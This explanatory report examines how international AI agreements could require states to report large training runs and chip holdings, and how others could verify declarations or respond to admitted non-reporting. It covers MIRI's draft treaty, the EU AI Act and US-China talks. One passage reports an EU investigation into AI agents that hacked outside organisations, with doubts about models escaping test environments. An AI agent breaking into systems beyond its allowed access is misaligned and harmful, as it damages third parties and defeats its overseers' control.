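# Verifying and enforcing compute reporting under international AI agreements when a party admits it did not report

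## What would an AI compute agreement require its parties to report?

An AI compute agreement would be a treaty under which states tell one another about the largest computations used to produce AI models and the chips that run them. "Compute" means both the computing work and the hardware that does it. The approach comes from arms control, where governments have long exchanged inventories of ships and missiles so that each can judge what the others are doing. No such agreement on AI is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for incidents, but neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

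Several groups have nonetheless drafted terms specific enough to show what a party would have to declare and what would count as a failure to declare it. When a party admits such a failure, the others have to establish whether the admission covers everything, and then decide how to respond. Both depend on what the party was required to declare.

### Why compute

Governments that worry about advanced AI care about the amount of computation behind a model only as a clue to what the model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say they would prefer to limit training according to the capabilities of the finished system. However, nobody can confidently predict those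 capabilities before training, while the number of operations is fairly easy to define and measure. The European Commission also uses training compute in its guidelines on general-purpose AI. It calls this measure an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most appropriate one for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

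Compute is also easier to trace than a new training method because it depends on physical equipment. Training a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current ability, takes thousands of specialised chips, along with the power, cooling and networking to run them together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that follows. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Sales through so few suppliers leave records. The paper cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

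The size of a training run becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so after two years a run of the same size would produce the ability that once took nine times the compute. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, added in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that "reasoning" models can gain abilities by using more computation when answering, without a new training run. A party could therefore report every run faithfully and still surprise the others with what its models can do. Daley concludes that compute is defensible as a warning indicator in the near term, because a large run is a visible industrial event that produces evidence before the model is finished, but that it will not remain adequate permanently.

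### Units, and how to count

An AI model consists largely of numerical parameters, and a training run is a computation that sets or changes them. Scher and colleagues define training broadly, including both pre-training, the first and usually general stage on large datasets, and later work such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A narrow definition would make evasion easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and spreading a run across reporting boundaries among the ways to get around a threshold.

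Even honest parties could disagree about which compute to count. The EU guidelines, as described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, count compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the MIRI definition does not mention it. Two governments using these different rules could disagree about whether the same project had to be reported, which matters a good deal if one later accuses the other of concealment.

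A run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Agreements need both quantities, and their abbreviations are easy to confuse. For speed, the drafts use the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. The specification sheet in Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* gives a figure twice as high, 1,979 trillion, with a note that it assumes "sparsity", a mode that saves work by skipping zeros. A party that used the higher figure in its declaration without adjusting for sparsity would double its estimate.

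With these units, the size of a run follows from four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days and achieves 40 per cent of their peak speed. The cluster's peak speed is 10,000 × 990 trillion, or 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 40 per cent of that is 3.96 × 10¹⁸. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the training run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

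Outsiders may be able to learn the number of chips and the dates, but the share of peak is in the operator's own records. The same cluster would have performed 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a 30 per cent share and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 per cent. An agreement would therefore need a tolerance, so that a poor estimate is not mistaken for a false declaration. The EU guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Compute can also be estimated from the model's parameters instead of the hardware. *Training compute thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses both methods and notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures.

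A reporting threshold is the size above which a report becomes compulsory. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that negotiators can set it in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. A threshold in total FLOP applies to a particular run, while one in FLOP per second applies to an installation, whatever it is being used for. The latter also closes a gap, since even a slow cluster will reach a large total if it runs for long enough.

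### Two model duties

Daley's design is the simpler of the two, and he presents it as a test case, not as a text for signature. The United States and China would have to declare in advance, and submit to monitoring, any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Daley does not give a figure for that threshold. He also sets no limit on what either side may train, so the agreement would give the two governments warning of larger models without stopping either from building them.

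The MIRI draft of November 2025 (Scher et al.) would require parties to report much more, because its purpose is to stop frontier training altogether. It combines thresholds for training runs with a threshold for hardware.

| What a party has or plans | What the MIRI draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before the start, approval, monitoring |
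| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Ban |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration, and monitoring on site |

The report on a planned run would have to include the training code, the training data and an estimate of total FLOP, although inspectors would see the data only under supervision. Each party would also submit a register of its chips within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 is high for a private person, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It is low by industrial standards, since three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would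 exceed it.

Scher and colleagues chose the figures to fit together. They calculate that 16 H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half of peak, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could thus cross the reporting threshold in about a week, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would pass 10²² FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10²⁴ in just under three days, and by the end of its 90 days it would reach 31 times the banned level. The practical reason to require the report before the run begins is that, at this scale, a declaration filed at the end of the first week would come several days after the violation.

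Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses that need further study, but the general requirements are more widely shared. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include some reporting of compute use.

The MIRI draft also requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds on its own territory, by whatever means, to report the run to the agreement's technical body and halt it if it is still going. Parties must therefore disclose their own lapses under this draft, and a government that finds an undeclared run and does not report it commits a second breach.

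### Who owes the report, and to whom

Each party to a compute agreement reports because the others do. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) distinguishes two nuclear traditions that writers on AI often conflate. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks inside a state that a civilian nuclear programme remains civilian, and the state is non-compliant if it refuses or violates the Agency's safeguards. In the other, rival states agree on limits or on transparency, and the parties themselves judge whether the behaviour they observe fits what they agreed. Compute agreements borrow inventories and a technical secretariat from the first tradition, but they are bargains between parties, as in the second. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for such bargains the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties gave one another inventories of their capital ships,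 and the START I treaty of 1991, which provided for an exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for strategic arms.

Under reciprocal reporting, a party that does not report a run still receives its rival's declarations, so it gets warning without giving any. It is uncertain whether states would accept this exchange. Daley thinks it plausible if both sides expect development to continue, if neither believes that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up outweighs the gains from secrecy. If a lead in AI would prove decisive, the leading country would have little reason to take part. The MIRI draft is also not fully reciprocal. Its technical body would pass information about declared runs to the United States and China for their own verification, but the article on training gives no similar right to other parties that file the same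 reports.

Private companies hold most of the facts that states would have to report. A laboratory knows what it trained and a cloud provider knows which customer rented the chips, but their government may know neither. Daley proposes that national law require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for such legislation. Congress passed an act in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

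A state may still have to report training runs that only a company knows about. The MIRI draft requires a report on any large run "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", and makes no exception for a government that did not know. A ministry that concealed a military project and a ministry that a company deceived would both have failed to report. If a party admitted such a failure, the other parties would want to know whether it had concealed the run or been deceived about it.

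### Four ways to admit a failure to report

A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something in it is untrue, or incomplete, meaning that it omits something the party had to state. Admissions of non-reporting concern incomplete declarations. They come about in at least four ways, which put the other parties in rather different positions.

Disclosure before detection occurs when a party reports its own omission before anyone else has raised it. For example, an internal audit might find an unregistered cluster, or a company might confess to its regulator. At first, the other parties have only that party's account of the omission and no independent evidence.

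A party may admit to an undeclared data centre after other governments confront it with evidence, such as satellite images. That party has an incentive to admit only what the images already prove. Its admission may then add little about the site, while giving the other governments good reason to ask about sites they have not found.

A new government may admit to a programme that its predecessor hid. It may have no wish to protect the people responsible, and may gain from exposing them. But it may not know all the details, because the engineers may have left and the old government may have destroyed the logs of what the chips were doing.

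A party that openly refuses to report admits only that it is not declaring its runs. It denies wrongdoing, perhaps because it claims that the duty no longer binds it or that others broke the agreement first. The other parties don't need to prove the omission, but they still know nothing about the undeclared runs and cannot count on any help in finding out.

Real cases may fall between these categories. A government that expects to be exposed within days may rush to disclose, and its admission will look voluntary even though it was made under pressure. With compute, the date of the admission matters as much as its motive. Daley observes that a regime which catches a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If the developer in the earlier example admitted its 90-day run on day 10, the other parties would have 80 days to react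 before training finished. By day 100, the model would already exist, and they would have to find out where the copies were.

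## Which duties to report large training runs exist today?

No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 requires a state to tell another about its large training runs, so a government that secretly trained a very large model today would have no reporting violation to admit. The US-China incident channel does not cover compute, nor does a Council of Europe convention that provides for reports on how governments protect human rights from AI. The closest binding duty is in the European Union's AI Act, and it falls on companies rather than states.

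### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but keeps the word "AI". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not in the MIRI draft's narrower sense, so a treaty that used the term would need to define it.

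In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Each government would learn from such an exchange how the other tests models, but not which models it is training.

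Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is hard to tell what they agreed about AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the incident channel is not mentioned. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

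Bessent was more specific the same day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the meeting, and none is known to have followed. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be on the agenda.

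The September texts also leave the channel largely undefined. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These are informed guesses, and until the governments decide what counts as an incident, neither could show that the other had wrongly failed to report one.

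Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Compute reporting would need much the same foundations, so a working incident channel could make a later agreement on it easier to set up. But the channel could not replace compute reporting, because a large training run that goes to plan is not an incident, and an alert about an accident usually comes after the model is built.

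Few people following the talks expect them to go much further soon. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA. The United States is acting alone on chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Washington was also considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models. That would be a reporting duty, but it would concern finished models and the reports would go to the US government.

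### Other reports that governments have agreed on

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, contains a reporting duty between states. Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. These reports do not have to mention training runs. The convention also excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, so it would not cover the military projects that rival governments would most want to know about.

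The G7 also has a reporting framework, under its Hiroshima AI Process. Companies and other organisations answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage the risks of advanced AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary, so a company that does not take part has not breached a duty to report. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June summit did not mention it.

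The same review covers the larger meetings of that summer. All 193 UN member states took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. None of the outcomes that Tanner and colleagues list includes a duty to report compute. According to figures they cite from the UN's scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. An agreement between the two countries would cover most of that capacity, while one without the United States or without China would leave out a substantial share.

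### The EU's notification duty

The AI Act applies to companies that put AI models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. It has additional rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that place it in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The MIRI draft would ban new training at a tenth of that amount.

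Article 52 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, to notify the European Commission without delay. The deadline is two weeks after the model meets the criterion, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger could bring the notice forward considerably, because developers have to reserve chips well in advance and so, according to the Act's preamble, can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

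The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days. A company that counted the two-week notice period from that day could send its notice on about day 43 of a 90-day run. But the company had planned from the beginning to use three times the threshold, so the Commission could argue that the period began when the company made that plan. The MIRI draft rules out this argument by requiring the report before training starts.

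A provider may argue in its notice that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission then decides. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Other countries could learn from the list that a model exists, but the Act gives governments outside the Union no right to see how much compute was used to train it.

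The duty also has limits that would matter in an agreement between states. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. A laboratory that trained a very large model solely for its own use might therefore owe no notice. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

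### What happens to a provider that did not notify

If the Commission learns of a model that a provider should have notified it about, Article 52 allows the Commission to designate the model on its own initiative. The provider could admit the omission, or someone else could report it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

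The Commission can then investigate in stages. Article 91 allows it to request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the records behind a compute estimate. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and may request access to the source code to do so. Article 93 allows it to request corrective measures and, in serious cases, to have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

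These powers are better suited to examining a model than to finding out how many chips trained it. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises exclusively. A provider that admitted to one unreported model could expect close questions about it, but regulators would find it harder to check whether the provider's data centres had produced others.

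Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone duties on high-risk AI systems, and Mondaq's commentary on later enforcement gives the same maximum. That maximum also applies to a provider that ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly or incompletely. A company that admitted to one model but concealed a second when the Commission asked would therefore commit a further offence.

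The Act has no separate procedure for a provider that admits it failed to notify. A late notice brings the model under the right rules, but the missed deadline is still an infringement. Article 101 does not guarantee a lower fine for cooperation. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. An early admission could therefore reduce the fine indirectly, since it would shorten the infringement and might lead to such commitments.

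Companies that break most of the Act's other rules have more reason to expect leniency if they confess. Article 99, which governs those fines, requires authorities to consider how far the company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. The corresponding list in Article 101 includes neither factor. The Commission could still reduce a fine for a confession on grounds of proportionality, but a provider cannot count on it.

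### The first information requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler writes from direct experience of the Office's supervision and 29 August was a Saturday.

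Mondaq divides the requests into two sets. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal talks about compliance. On this description, neither set concerned a missed compute notification, so the Act's main reporting duty for large models has not yet been publicly tested.

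The Office aimed the second set at companies that had both missed a duty and stayed out of the informal talks. A company with the same gap in its paperwork that was already discussing it with the Office would not have been included. Cooperation may therefore help a company before any fine is in question, even though Article 101 does not mention it.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers of general-purpose models can be punished for ignoring a request, according to Mondaq and to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The rule is different for certain AI systems. According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about these and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading reply. No fine or other decision resulting from the August requests is publicly known so far.

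### Reporting in the United States

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty based directly on compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about planned or ongoing training runs above 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 101,000 H100s, compared with a threshold of 16 in the MIRI draft. The 10,000-chip cluster would have fallen well below the hardware threshold and needed 292 days to reach the training threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

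Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation. According to Tanner and colleagues, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. This access covers finished models. A federal agency that had to compile a declaration of American training runs would have no general reporting duty to rely on.

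Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The largest must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The act uses compute to determine which developers it covers, but does not require them to report each run or its size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

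The latest federal initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed in September 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements the US government negotiates when a foreign investment raises security concerns. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the one-page accord, by contrast, the companies "believe" each "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A company that skipped the audits and admitted it would face no legal penalty under the accord.

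## How can the other parties check a compute declaration?

The other parties have to check separately that a declaration is correct and that it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each check in two. To establish that a declaration is correct, the other parties check that each run took place as described and that it met any rules that apply. To establish that it is complete, they check that the party's declared data centres did no undeclared work and that the party has no undeclared data centres.

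Checking that a declaration is complete is harder than checking that its entries are accurate. Inspectors can check an entry by visiting the site and counting the chips, but an omission leaves them with no site to visit. Finding one undeclared cluster proves that a declaration is incomplete, but inspectors can't prove it is complete by searching more buildings and finding nothing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

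A party that wants to hide a run will try to evade the weakest check. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at that point, however good the other checks are. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Small omissions at declared and undeclared sites could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below that of the overall rule, perhaps at half.

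### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to locate chips without new technology. Each party would count the AI chips in its data centres and enter them in a register. Inspectors would then visit and use the chips' identifying numbers to check that each chip in a random sample is where it is registered. Between visits, the parties would use cameras and jointly monitor entrances, as START inspectors once did at missile plants, to detect whether anyone had moved chips in or out. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Scher and Thiergart think governments could register and count chips within a year, and monitor entrances jointly within two.

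Inspectors can keep the visits manageable by checking a random sample of the register's entries. If a share p of the entries is false and inspectors check k of them, the probability of finding at least one false entry is about 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 100 of the 10,000 chips in the cluster from the earlier example were missing, checking 300 would reveal the problem about 95 per cent of the time. However, the sample comes from the register, so it cannot include unregistered chips.

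Inspectors can look for unregistered chips by comparing the register with production and sales records. New chips are easier to follow, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones, but nobody has tracked the existing stock centrally. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and it attributed 1.12 million of these to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is still enough for a hundred clusters like the one in the example. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips in specific buildings, although it looked only for large buildings.

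Inspectors may not always have to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre. It rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive, and suggests export enforcement could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. Chips could also help confirm their own location by answering signals from servers at known places, because a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Scher and Thiergart estimate this would take two to four years to develop. Each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and they doubt that current chips protect such keys well enough against a determined state.

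### Searching for undeclared sites

Governments can use their own satellites to look for undeclared data centres without the other side's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of power and gives off the same amount as heat. It therefore needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

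This makes 10,000 H100-equivalents a rough limit for reliable detection, but the figure comes from that single public analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

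Electricity records provide a second clue, but inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see them. Data centres use a large, steady amount of power, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors can therefore use power data to help decide which buildings to examine, but not to confirm that a building contains AI chips.

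Proposed reporting thresholds are often much lower than these detection limits. Three of the eight proposals require monitoring or licensing for clusters above a set size. The MIRI draft sets that size at 16 H100-equivalents, and the other two use processing speeds equal to about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

At 40 per cent of peak, the share in the earlier example, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They would reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and the 10²⁴ FLOP at which its ban applies in about five years. MIRI's more generous assumptions give shorter times. An undeclared cluster just below the 16-H100 threshold could still carry out several reportable runs between quarterly updates of the register.

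A larger hidden cluster would be a more serious problem. At the same share of peak, about 325 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and a cluster that size is only a thirtieth as large as those analysts can reliably find on satellite images. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law, would take about 32,500 H100s over the same period. Satellite images would help enforce a threshold that high, as long as the chips were all in one place.

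Searching for buildings may not be enough to check a compute declaration, because developers can train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on such a search. They add that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips.

### Checking what the chips did

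Counting chips shows only how much a party could have trained, so inspectors also need records of the work it did. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the operator logs each job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The log includes the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen parts of the job in a data centre that both sides trust. If rerunning from one saved copy produces approximately the next, the operator probably did the work it described. Baker and colleagues warn that a party might be able to fabricate results that pass this test, so inspectors would need other tests as well.

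Repeating parts of a job tests whether it was declared correctly. To test whether a declared site has left any jobs out, inspectors can add up the time that the verified jobs took and compare it with the time the chips were available. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The 10,000-chip cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the verified jobs accounted for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 1.08 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That exceeds the MIRI ban but is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out a single undeclared run of 10²² FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03 per cent of the cluster's capacity. Probably no method could achieve that at a working data centre.

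Repeating a job also requires access to a developer's most valuable secrets. The proposed solution is a data centre that both sides trust, but none exists yet. Scher and Thiergart think building one could take years of collaboration, because each government would worry that suppliers had planted weaknesses in the chips.

Sensors would give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the operator's logs. Power meters can show whether the chips used more electricity than the declared jobs needed. Network taps can record a sample of the data passing between chips and reveal work that does not match the declaration. Baker and colleagues expect both kinds of sensor to need considerable research. The most informative taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chips, and precise monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in all.

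The most detailed design from 2026 places the taps at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash of everything entering or leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the original traffic. The inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. By the sampling formula above, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

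Neither side has to trust the other's processors in this design, because the operator can use a passive optical splitter to see exactly what the inspectors receive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to make it very difficult to send the results of an undeclared run out of the building unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the run. It works only if someone also monitors the building for other connections, and it would not help find an undeclared data centre.

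Another approach does not require inspectors to see what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The groups could still answer users' text queries but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with cameras and visits, using slightly modified versions of existing equipment. However, the slow connections might also prevent legitimate uses such as generating video. Chips that can only run models would be simpler to check. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from March 2026, notes a growing market for chips specialised for running models, but says a determined state might still be able to train on them.

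Chips could also produce signed records of their own work. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to evaluate AI models confidentially. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a state. If governments had to replace insecure chips, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

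### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a hidden project may reveal it, and inspectors can start talking to them without waiting for new hardware. Large models have taken many people to build. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out others who could notice a violation, such as data centre maintenance staff.

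Baker and colleagues propose that employees should be able to see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. Otherwise, an engineer might know about a training run but not know that the government had failed to report it. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a state to silence potential whistleblowers, and anonymous reporting or financial rewards could encourage them to come forward. Inspectors would interview a range of staff about the same agreed topics and look for inconsistencies.

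These methods can uncover both false entries and omissions, which few technical methods can do. Their reliability is uncertain because a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal staff, which may become easier if AI systems take over more of the research. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other government's cooperation, but they may be reluctant to share it in a form that other parties can check. Inspectors may still depend on these agencies. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

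### Challenge inspections

If one party suspects a particular building in another's territory, it could request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include such inspections. Inspectors could look for AI chips, examine the power and cooling equipment, and question staff. If they found an unregistered cluster, they would have direct proof that the declaration was incomplete.

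Baker and colleagues class inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to other methods, since satellite images, a whistleblower or some other source must first identify the site. Finding the chips would not show what the party had used them for, and an undeclared site may lack the logs and sensor records that inspectors could consult at a declared one.

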